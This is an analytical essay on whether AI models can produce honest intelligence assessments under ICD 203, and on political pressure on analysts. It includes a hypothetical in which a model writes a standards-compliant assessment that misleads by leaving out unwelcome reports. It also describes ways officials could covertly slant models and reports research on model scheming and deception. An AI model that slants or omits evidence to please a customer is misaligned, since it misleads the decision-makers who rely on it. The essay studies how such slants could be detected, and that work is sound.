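People are vulnerable to the same drift. The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise detached from the mission. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms reward speed and easy reading over deeper understanding, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

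### A compliant assessment that misleads

Suppose the commander hopes to send troops home and asks a model about the neighboring army. The model writes this invented assessment:

> An attack across the northern border before June 30 is unlikely (20–45 percent). We have moderate confidence in this judgment because three independent sources support it, but none has access to the army's senior commanders. Clear satellite photographs from June 3 show about 60 fuel trucks at two forward depots. An order we intercepted on June 4 describes an exercise ending on June 20, although the army may have wanted us to read it. A foreign attaché who has reported reliably for four years watched the trucks arrive and told us on June 5 that they matched last year's exercise. We assume the army needs bridging equipment to cross the river in force. If it does not, an attack is more likely than we judge. The exercise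 could also be cover for an attack. The arrival of bridging equipment, which we have not seen, would support that explanation. Our judgment has not changed since May because the new reports fit the exercise we expected. The border force can do its job with fewer troops if we are right, and will have about two days' warning if we are wrong. The attached map shows the depots and crossing points.

The draft describes its sources, gives a likelihood and a confidence level in separate sentences, and labels its assumption. It offers an alternative, addresses the commander's decision, puts the main point first, explains why the judgment hasn't changed, commits to a date and includes a map. Suppose every factual statement is true and every endnote cites a real document.

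The agency's file also contains two reports that the draft doesn't mention. The army has opened a field hospital near one of the depots and stocked it with blood, and it has canceled all leave through August.

Suppose the evidence in the draft justifies an estimate of 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a stocked field hospital is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, and that canceled leave is twice as likely. If the two reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight, to 24 to 7, or about 77 percent. An honest summary of the whole file would have called the attack "likely".

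The omission breaks ICD 203's rules on contrary information and available sources, but a reviewer who has only the draft and its endnotes can't detect it. The alternative even makes the draft look more careful, because it includes equipment for the commander to watch for. That equipment hasn't arrived, and the alternative leaves out the warning signs that have already appeared.

An omission test would catch it. The tester lists every report in the file that the draft left out, adds them one at a time to the evidence the draft used, and has a model or a second analyst estimate the likelihood again. Any report that moves the estimate into a different band belongs in the assessment. The tester should also add them in groups, because several weak signs can matter together. Software could do this for hundreds of reports, although people would have to review those it flags. Requesting a new draft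 with the commander's wish reversed would then help show why the reports were missing.

MASK would find no false statement about the trucks, the order or the attaché, because it tests for stated falsehoods and not for omissions. The headline could still be dishonest, and a tester can check by giving the model the whole file in fresh sessions and asking for the likelihood, without mentioning what anyone hopes the answer will be. If the model consistently answers about 77 percent, it wrote "unlikely" while holding a different view, and the draft was dishonest. If it consistently answers 30 percent, it probably weighs the field hospital evidence badly. A third possibility is that its search never returned the two reports, in which case it honestly summarized what it had. In all three cases, the page would be the same and would meet the standards.

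### Why the standards are still necessary

Each test of that assessment depended on something the standards had required. The tester could compare 77 percent with "unlikely" because the draft committed to a likelihood and a date. The endnotes made it possible to work out which reports were missing. Because the draft stated its assumption, an engineer could point out that the river is shallow in June.

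An AI analyst has to meet the standards to demonstrate that it is honest, though meeting them isn't enough. Without them, the model might have written that tensions persist but the situation appears manageable. Nobody could score that sentence, trace it to a source or show that it contradicted what the model believed. A model, like a person, can be honest without following ICD 203 by saying what it thinks, but a customer who can't visit the depots couldn't tell that model from a dishonest one.

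The standards also make some kinds of dishonesty harder. A model that must cite real documents can't invent a source, such as an attaché, so it has to mislead by choosing which evidence to include. That selection leaves traces in the file, which someone can find by checking it.

The serious objection is that compliance makes a misleading draft more persuasive. Participants in a study by Salehi and colleagues rated the same algorithms as more accurate when they came with more explanation, and a commander may likewise trust a slanted assessment more because it has endnotes and a map. An agency that runs only the format checks could make its customers more confident without informing them any better. Until it can also test drafts for omissions and for the influence of the customer's wishes, it would be safer to give AI drafts to analysts who know the subject than to customers unfamiliar with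 it.

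## What happens when the honest assessment is unwelcome

An agency will test AI drafts for slant only if its leaders want to know the result, and they may not. In 2025 the Trump administration fired three senior intelligence officials whose organizations had contradicted the president. Advocates of an honest AI analyst usually assume that leaders will want to know, because a government that acts on flattering intelligence is likely to be surprised eventually.

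### The Venezuela memo

Early in 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government controlled the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. The council's senior analysts, who work in ODNI, write assessments for the whole intelligence community. Their answer had legal consequences because the administration wanted to deport alleged gang members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which appears to require a link to a foreign government.

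On February 26 the council concluded that the government did not control the gang. On March 15 President Trump invoked the act anyway, declaring that the gang was acting at the government's direction. Five days later The New York Times reported on the assessment.

Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence (DNI), told the council by email to "rethink" its work. Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the Times learned of the emails' contents from people briefed on them. Kent wanted a version that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he asked for the memo to be rewritten "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. He also wanted it to blame President Biden's border policy, adding, "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not."

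The new memo, dated April 7, kept the main judgment that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly dissented, arguing that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Its evidence came from migrants in custody. Most other agencies didn't find this credible, partly because they had seen none of the messages or payments they would expect from such an operation.

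Joe Kent was reportedly pleased with the memo and had it declassified, but it contradicted the president. The ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed in a challenge to the deportations, asked a federal appeals court to consider the memo because the government had relied on an FBI report and left out the contrary assessment. Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* reported that in May Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

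The request may have been innocent. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that policymakers often ask analysts to revisit old judgments, and that new interviews with migrants had come in since February. Such a request becomes pressure when the person making it signals a preferred result. ODNI called the Times story "false and fabricated", and Joe Kent's defenders say he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew.

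New interviews could justify an update, but they don't explain the April 3 email, if the Times reported it correctly, because whether someone can use a document against the president is irrelevant to who controls a gang. The emails are therefore good evidence of pressure, and also evidence that it failed, at least on the main judgment.

The analytic standards may have helped make the conclusion harder to reverse. According to CSIS, half a page of the memo explained how analysts had weighed the law enforcement sources, and the memo listed developments that would change their minds. Anyone who wanted to reverse the conclusion would also have had to rewrite that half page and explain why the migrants were now more credible.

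### The Iran strikes and 37 security clearances

In June 2025, eight months before the war described earlier, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The president said the strikes had "obliterated" them. A leaked initial assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months.

That August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Toropin, Jalonick and Price (2025) cite no official reason in *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*, so the link to the assessment is an inference from earlier events, though a reasonable one that others also drew. Sen. Mark Warner, in his office's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the Firing* (2025), accuses the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test".

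The same week, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials and published their names. Her memo accused them of some or all of a list of offenses, including politicizing intelligence, mishandling classified information and failing to follow "professional analytic tradecraft standards". House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) asked her for the evidence against each person and whether she had followed the usual procedures. They noted that one of the 37 had been leading the National Security Agency's work on AI.

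Harry Hannah, who had worked in the intelligence community for 41 years, learned from a friend that he was on the list. In *Purged by Tweet* (2026), he says he received no warning, interview, specific allegation or explanation, and a year later still didn't know what he had supposedly done. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented intelligence officers and was suing the administration over his own clearance, said that naming the officials may have broken the law (Axios, *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials*, 2025).

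Curlee argues that the firings and revocations are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. This is plausible, but no public study has measured whether assessments have changed. The agencies could compare forecasts from before and after 2025 to see whether analysts are now less willing to predict unwelcome events, or more often wrong about them. Some analysts still deliver bad news, since US intelligence warned about the Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 war with Iran.

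The staff cuts at ODNI are weaker evidence of punishment. About 200 people had left by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but no public evidence ties most of the departures to any assessment. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some current and former officials saw merit in a smaller office but thought the administration was shrinking it haphazardly. In CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, one source described the first cuts under the acting director, Bill Pulte, as thoughtful and methodical.

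A quarrel between agencies has also reduced the number of assessments in which they must face one another's objections. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and has only partly resumed.

### The administration's reply

The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. Gabbard's office said the two firings at the council were meant to end "weaponization and politicization", according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). ODNI's *First 100 Days* (2025) presents earlier clearance revocations and leak investigations as ways to ensure apolitical analysis.

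The principle is sound, since ICD 203 forbids analysts to slant their work against a policy as well as for it, and an agency's leaders should correct analysts who do. The important question is whether the administration has shown that these particular people slanted their work.

Its strongest example is the CIA's retraction or revision of 19 products, because it concerns specific documents. The agency released three of them, according to Lyngaas in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, so outsiders can judge the criticism for themselves. The example is weaker because of who chose the products. Sen. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, objects in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals, not to the political appointees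 on the president's advisory board who recommended the retractions.

A blind review could settle much of this. The CIA could mix the 19 products with others from the same years and have career reviewers score them all without knowing which the board had picked. If the 19 scored clearly worse, the board would have a strong case. Reviewers could also look for products with similar faults that supported the administration's policies. If the board read those and passed them, it applied the standards to only one side.

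The clearance revocations are much harder to defend, because the administration has published no evidence against each individual. Breaking the tradecraft standards is also a poor reason to end a career unless several reviewers agree, because a single rater's scores are so unreliable.

Whether a customer wants candor depends partly on what the assessment is for. A commander deciding whether to reinforce a border needs the truth, because a flattering mistake could lose the battle. An official who has already decided, and needs a finding to defend the decision in court or on television, can use only an answer that supports it. The White House was the first kind of customer when it asked about Venezuela in January and the second kind by the end of March. A company selling honest AI to the government would have to serve both kinds of customer.

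### How the same pressure could reach a model

No public evidence shows that a US agency has deliberately slanted an AI model's assessments. An agency could do so in several ways, which the Venezuela question illustrates.

An official could ask several companies' models the same question and buy the model whose answer suited the policy. Companies might then learn from lost contracts which answers to avoid, much as analysts learn from the drafts their managers reject.

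System instructions are standing directions that a model receives before every request, and users often can't see them. An instruction to "treat migration from hostile states as organized unless the evidence shows otherwise" would reverse the burden of proof on the question in dispute, while sounding like ordinary guidance. ICD 203 requires analysts to state such an assumption in the assessment, but they can't disclose an instruction they haven't seen.

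Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and an agency might reasonably fine-tune a model on its own approved assessments. If leaders had first withdrawn the assessments they considered biased, the model would train on the rest and learn the leaders' judgment about which conclusions are acceptable, whether that judgment was right or wrong.

Most agencies would have a model search a chosen collection of files. If that collection included the migrants' statements but left out the other agencies' reasons for doubting them, even an honest model could reach the FBI's conclusion or a stronger one, without anyone altering the model.

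**Repeated queries.** A model's answers vary from run to run. If a fraction s of its runs give the answer an official wants, the chance of getting that answer at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each run has a 10 percent chance of producing the assessment an official wants, 20 independent runs have an 88 percent chance of producing it at least once. The official can then keep one favorable draft and delete the other 19. An agency can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting the middle estimate.

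Joe Kent's emails would make good test material. A tester could give a model the evidence available in April 2025 and ask for an assessment, then repeat the request with the demand for "basic common sense" added. Apart from normal variation between runs, any difference in the main judgment would be due to the demand. The tester would need to use invented names or a model trained before the affair became public, because a current model's training data may include the outcome.

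### What a person can do that a model can't

Collins agreed to some of Joe Kent's edits but didn't reverse the judgment. The FBI recorded its disagreement in the text. People briefed on the emails described them to reporters, and CSIS takes the emails' circulation as a sign that some recipients were worried. An analyst can also go to the ombuds, or resign and speak publicly, as Curlee did after 20 years at the CIA.

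A model has few of these options. It can refuse a request or add a warning to its draft, but whoever controls its instructions can remove the warning or try another model. In a new session it usually has no record of the earlier draft, so it can't object that someone has changed the conclusion.

One advantage of models is that nobody can intimidate them with the loss of a job or a clearance. If Joe Kent had questioned a model in March, it would have answered the next user as if nothing had happened. But a person still has to sign the assessment and can be intimidated in this way.

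Perhaps most seriously, an official would no longer need analysts' cooperation to get a document. Joe Kent had to persuade the council because only the council could write a council memo. A political aide with a capable model could produce six pages in the same style in an afternoon, with endnotes and approved terms for likelihood. It wouldn't be an official assessment, but the president might read it instead of one. An agency can protect against this only by controlling who may issue a document under its name.

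### Whether logs would expose the pressure

An investigator can rerun a model to look for signs of pressure, but only if the agency has kept the prompt, the instructions, the documents, the model version and every draft.

Detecting different kinds of pressure would require different records. A list of all the runs would show that someone had discarded 19 drafts. A history of the system instructions would show who had added the sentence about hostile states, and when. The investigator would also need a record of which documents the collection included and which it left out.

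A slant introduced by fine-tuning is harder to detect because every customer gets it, whatever answer they want, so reversing the customer's wish doesn't expose it. The investigator would have to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same files, preferably including past cases with known outcomes. This requires a saved copy of the original model, which the supplier might have retired.

Some pressure would not appear in the log. An official who knows that the system records every prompt can tell the analyst in person what to type. Careful logging might therefore lead officials to pressure analysts directly, which is harder to prove.

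The Venezuela affair also suggests that records are only useful if someone independent can read them. The emails and the two dated memos were records of a kind, and the public learned of the pressure because people described the emails to reporters and the government released the second memo under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress can't count on seeing such material promptly. According to Banco and Landay, lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office in June 2025 and again in January 2026. When Pulte became acting director, Warner and Himes (2026), the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wrote to remind him of his legal duty to preserve records.

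Logging a model's prompts and drafts would make pressure easier to detect, provided that the people under investigation can't edit the log. An inspector general would be better placed to keep the log than the office that wrote the assessment. The log would also have to be complete. A partial one could be worse than none, because an official could point to a clean prompt and a single draft as proof that nobody had interfered.

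### The "truth-seeking" rules for federal AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

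The first principle could almost have come from ICD 203. A model that changed its findings to please an official would violate that principle, regardless of the official's party.

The neutrality rule has an exception that matters for intelligence work. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This sensibly lets someone ask for a partisan speech, but it also permits a slanted assessment that an official asks for. The rule restricts the company that made the model, while in the Venezuela case the pressure came from the government.

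In December, the budget office followed with guidance. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system instructions, content filters, tests of political bias, and changes made by resellers, including fine-tuning. The agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation, and the order lets it charge the seller for removing the model.

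These questions are useful and cover several ways someone could slant a model. From the answers, the agency learns how the company has shaped the model. But the questions don't require the agency to tell Congress or the public how its own officials have shaped it since.

Most AI used for intelligence analysis falls outside the guidance. The order directed the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which by law include systems used for intelligence activities. The guidance exempts these systems completely, although applying the principles to them is "encouraged" where practicable. It refers agencies to other policies for them, including ODNI's AI ethics principles. The binding rules on honesty for an AI analyst are therefore still ICD 203 and ICD 505, along with the June 2026 memorandum's ban on embedding ideological bias.

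Supporters see the order as a matter of accuracy. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, said the government's models would have to meet a standard of truthfulness and not sacrifice it to ideological bias, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

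The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that the order may make developers reluctant to build tools that examine racial inequality. Hickok (2026) thinks the budget office's guidance is too weak because it lets sellers evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found the guidance less political than the order and closer to how the government would treat any high-risk contract.

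Both criticisms have some force. A company that may lose a contract over a "dogma" has to guess what officials will count as one, and the safest guess is whatever the current administration dislikes. The remedy is to define violations by tests that don't depend on who is in office. The guidance already mentions one, which is to give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in political direction and compare the answers. If agencies required that test and published the prompts they used, a later administration could apply it just as easily.

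### Who may shape the model

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is partly about who gets to decide how a model behaves. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

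The Pentagon and Anthropic each worried about what the other might do with the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, feared that a rogue developer "could poison the model" so that it disobeyed or tricked its users, Defense One reported. An Anthropic official said the company had never confirmed that Claude was reliable enough to compile target lists and couldn't see how the military was using the model. Anthropic learned only after the January 2026 raid on Venezuela that the military had used its tools to plan it.

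The courts have split so far. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

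The government is right that a developer can influence a model's judgments, and that an agency may not notice. But so can every other developer, so switching developers only changes which company has the influence. An agency can reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own network, where the developer can't alter it. But the original training would still affect every answer, and the agency's own officials could then change the model without any outsider knowing.

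A limit on how a customer may use a model is different from a slant in the model's conclusions. If Claude openly declined to pick targets, the commander would know to ask someone else. If it accepted the task and quietly wrote a weaker assessment, it would break ICD 203 whatever its developer's motives. The same would be true if an official's change to the model caused the slant. An agency could guard against slants from either source by keeping a set of test cases that neither the supplier nor the officials who use the assessments can edit, and running it whenever either changes the model.

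## Whether the demand funds and legitimizes honesty research

Someone has to pay for test cases like these and for the research needed to design them. Honesty research covers work on measuring and reducing sycophancy, deception, confabulation and false confidence in AI models. Agencies bound by ICD 203 have a reason to care about all four, so they look like natural patrons. The argument that they will pay has five steps:

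1. Intelligence agencies need honest analysis.
2. The models they can buy don't reliably produce it.
3. Human reviewers and retrieval from trusted documents can't make up the difference.
4. Agencies therefore pay for research that might.
5. That research is also what alignment needs, alignment being the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. The third is only partly true, and the public sums behind the fourth are small. The fifth depends on what kind of honesty an agency wants to buy.

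### Whether agencies need to pay

Some customers don't want candor, as the Venezuela affair showed, and those officials also influence budgets. In August 2025 Gabbard, then DNI, said the intelligence community should "find the truth and provide objective, unbiased, timely intelligence". She was announcing cuts of more than $700 million a year to ODNI's budget, according to AP's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce* (2025). The cuts may have removed real waste, but a leader can endorse the language of ICD 203 while shrinking the office that houses the community's main research agency.

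The hospital experiment showed that models fall short, but they also change faster than research programs. That research agency, IARPA, published the draft call for its main program on language models, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), in October 2023, with proposals due the following February. Hansen (2024) reported in *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program* that the program had begun that year, but IARPA now gives its start as 2026. Either way, teams that wrote their proposals when GPT-4 was current are still working several generations of models later. Before the program ends, developers will probably fix some of the faults those teams set out to study.

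The claim that review and retrieval can't close the gap is the weakest of the first three. Retrieval removes most invented sources. Reversing the customer's wish and adding back omitted reports take software and staff time, but no new science. An agency can also keep models away from key judgments. In its draft call, IARPA accepted that projects might either correct models' weaknesses or find ways "to work resiliently with imperfect models", and it asked for tools comparable to virus scanners. A buyer can reasonably settle for ways to work with imperfect models, but they aren't enough for someone who wants the models themselves to become honest.

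Outside checks can't easily explain why a model chose one method over another, or catch a slant that appears in every run regardless of what the customer wants. Solving those problems requires research on the model itself.

### What IARPA pays for

IARPA's *BENGAL* page describes a two-year program with five main contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their work. The contractors study hallucination, the protection of sensitive information, and ways to get reliable information from biased or poisoned sources. Only the work on hallucination is clearly honesty research, though better source evaluation would help analysts meet ICD 203's first rule.

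The 2023 call included a fourth topic, which IARPA listed first and which is the closest of the four to sycophancy. It concerned biases in a model's output that might "suppress or promote relevant content with the effect of misleading a user", as the invented border assessment did by leaving out the field hospital. IARPA also wanted tools that would find analysts' blind spots and show them how other groups might see the same event. Hansen still listed the topic in 2024, but it is the only one of the four missing from IARPA's current page, even though the program's name still begins with "Bias Effects". IARPA gives no reason. It may have received no proposals it liked, or the word "bias" may have become politically awkward in Washington.

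Some of that work may have survived under another heading. Adams (2026), in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, describes a BENGAL project led by Kathleen McKeown at Columbia, with Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji at the University of Illinois. One aim is to train models to recognize when they don't know enough and to say so. The team studies how consistent a model's answers are at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the wording is. A consistent answer suggests that the model knows it rather than guessing. Hakkani-Tur says this works better than standard measures, but that no method can yet detect a model that is confidently wrong at every temperature.

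A model that had learned to give the same false answer every time would presumably also go undetected. The method measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, which helps with ICD 203's rule on uncertainty but doesn't distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie.

The Illinois researchers have also found that models agree more with earlier statements in a conversation when the transcript attributes them to humans. They are testing whether it helps to attribute the statements to AI agents instead, or to turn the conversation into a plain list of facts. This is effectively sycophancy research, though it isn't called that, and an agency could try a similar approach immediately by removing an official's name from the remarks it gives a model. It couldn't remove every name, because ICD 203 requires analysts to consider a source's identity and possible motives. A sensible compromise would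 be to remove the customer's name but keep the names of sources.

IARPA's other relevant program, REASON, helps people more than it studies models. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the intelligence failure on Iraq to justify the program. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who made it up, and evidence of his fabrications never reached policymakers. IARPA wants the REASON software to work like a grammar checker, suggesting missed evidence as the analyst writes.

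IARPA planned for REASON to run nearly four years, and proposals were due in May 2023, so the program should last until about 2027 if it is on schedule. IARPA doesn't list the contractors, the cost or an end date on the program's page. The software could catch a slanted AI draft by finding reports the draft left out. But a model also selects which evidence to suggest and could favor evidence for what the analyst already believes, so REASON needs honesty research at least as much as it contributes to it.

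None of IARPA's five newest AI programs, released in April and designed to deliver tools faster (IARPA, 2026), is about honesty. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes programs on circuit design, coded language, locating videos by sound, assessing neurological conditions from video, and monitoring change with satellite and location data. The monitoring program would build an AI agent that answers intelligence questions, so it will create a new need for honesty tests, but it is not a program to develop them.

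### Defense, homeland security and Britain

The Department of Homeland Security paid for the trials of MAST, the scorecard whose features raised users' trust without clearly improving their performance. ASU News' *Trust, but verify* says the project should help government and industry buy AI that people "will feel confident in using", a goal that a dishonest system could meet.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has come closer to the problem of sycophancy. Its *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* describes a program, FACT, based on the observation that companies have an incentive to make AI pleasant to use, which may lead users to accept its answers without thinking. FACT funds software that slows a conversation at important moments by stating its assumptions or asking whether the user has considered other options. If an official asked why an army was preparing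 to invade, such a system might answer that the file doesn't establish that the army is preparing to invade.

In February 2024, Krishnaswamy announced a contract for Colorado State and Brandeis universities in *DARPA FACT AIE Award*. The team argues that language models have an incentive to accept a user's premises, "even if false or faulty", because they can't keep track of what the user believes and whether it is true. Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you* describes another FACT team, which includes the University of Illinois and the University of Southern California and is concerned with models' false certainty.

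The largest current effort is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June, lists challenges that include building models that recognize their own uncertainty, addressing fluent but unfaithful explanations, and testing for deception. All of these matter for honesty, though the agenda never mentions sycophancy or ICD 203. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduces a letter in which the program's manager, Matthew Marge, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead but not computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. In August 2026, GovSignals, which runs the program's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active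 projects or published results.

By November the program had a second set of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a new heading, "AI Assurance", which includes work on whether people can justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, a problem for any agency that buys a new model every few months.

In September, DARPA also invited small businesses to build a simulated market that would reveal AI systems' hidden preferences. The agency was worried that AI might impair soldiers' judgment, amplify delusions or deceive. The winning companies will watch how agents built on at least ten different AI models bid, cooperate and mislead one another. The design is attractive because bids are easy to score. But someone would have to test both behaviors in the same model to learn whether a model that bluffs in an auction also slants an intelligence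 assessment.

| Program | Funder | Recipients | Published sum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENGAL | IARPA | Five main contractors, with partners | Not stated | Running |
| REASON | IARPA | Not stated | Not stated | Probably running, on the 2023 schedule |
| MAST trials | Homeland Security | Arizona State University | Not stated | Results published in 2024 |
| FACT | DARPA | Two university teams or more | Not stated | Awards date from about 2024 |
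| AI Forge | DARPA and partners | US universities | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | No active projects in August |
| Simulated market | DARPA | Small businesses | Not stated | Applications closed October 23 |

The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* reports another award, $1.8 million for Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks for the robustness and accuracy of language models. This work overlaps with honesty research but is not the same, because an accurate model can still lie under pressure.

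Britain has funded honesty research more directly. In July 2025 the government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from the government and its partners. That spring, the institute's alignment team had said its initial focus was training honest AI systems. This is a closer match than anything in the table, but the institute gave the risk from advanced AI as its reason, not the needs of intelligence analysts.

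The research question that best fits ICD 203 has no public money behind it. Air University posted it for the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing, who want to know how to verify that a language model meets the standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. MAST leaves out the first two. The posted question has no budget, deadline or contractor, and a student might take it up or nobody might. It is evidence that someone in the military wants an answer, but not that anyone will pay for one. BENGAL's contractors, by contrast, had to propose and justify numerical targets, face testing three times a year and deliver working software.

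### What developers do for their own reasons

Commercial pressure pushes developers both toward and away from sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behavior. Users often like this, which gives companies a reason to leave it alone. But users also complain when flattery becomes absurd, as they did before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025. Complaints are therefore most likely to correct flattery that users notice, and less likely to correct a slightly optimistic estimate that an official has no reason to question.

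Lawsuits add a stronger motive. In its September call, DARPA says court cases have led AI companies to look for ways to measure their systems' influence on users, and it predicts "strong market demand" for such tests. In the AI Forge agenda, however, DARPA says that its challenges receive too little money because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. These statements could both be true of different problems. A company sued over a user's delusions has good reason to study delusions, but a badly calibrated forecast of a border attack is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, especially if the forecast is secret.

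Developers also pay for research on deception, which government programs have barely addressed. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. On their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Some of this improvement occurred because the trained models more often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so an intelligence agency would want to know how much of it remains in ordinary use.

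On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

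OpenAI chose for its own reasons to hold back GPT-6.1, a flagship product, partly because it was dishonest. Nothing in that account involves ICD 203 or an intelligence customer. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and outsiders can't see what standard GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI would apply it again under more pressure from competitors. Still, the decision is better evidence of a working incentive than any grant in the table.

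### What government demand adds

IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* says the intelligence community is struggling with the same issues as the private sector. If so, agencies will get many improvements without paying for them, because banks, hospitals and law firms also want models that don't invent evidence, and they outnumber the agencies.

The added money is modest on any reasonable guess. Suppose AI Forge funds ten projects at its first-round cap, for a total of $15 million. If a third of that work concerned honesty, and half of that third would have happened anyway, the program would add $2.5 million of honesty research. These fractions are invented, but even if two-thirds of the work concerned honesty and none of it would have happened otherwise, the program would add only $10 million. By comparison, the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up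 to $200 million each in July 2025.

Government demand could matter more through those larger contracts. A purchase condition can influence a developer more than a grant can, because failing it means losing sales. For example, an agency could require that a model's estimates change by no more than five percentage points when a tester reverses the customer's stated wish, and that they do change when the evidence reverses. The agency could write this test into a contract and run it without new research.

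Agencies can also pay for work that developers would rather not do or can't do credibly. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon research chief who feared a rogue developer, said in March that his core concern about Anthropic was military dependence on a single untrustworthy tool. Whatever the merits of the Pentagon's dispute with the company, a central problem in deception research is detecting a model that behaves well in tests and differently in use. A developer can hardly be the only judge of whether it has hidden something in its own product. AI Forge offers universities access to advanced models and computing, which would let outside researchers investigate too.

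However, government demand is less independent than it seems. Eight leading AI companies helped decide on the AI Forge challenges at a workshop in January 2026, alongside AI chiefs from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The companies know the technical problems best, but they may prefer challenges that their products are likely to meet.

### Who cites the standards

Official backing can help even a poorly funded field. People who have no interest in speculative risks will listen to a researcher who says that an AI model must not mislead a commander. The researcher can make that argument in the government's own words by quoting ICD 203, which predates the political quarrels over AI safety.

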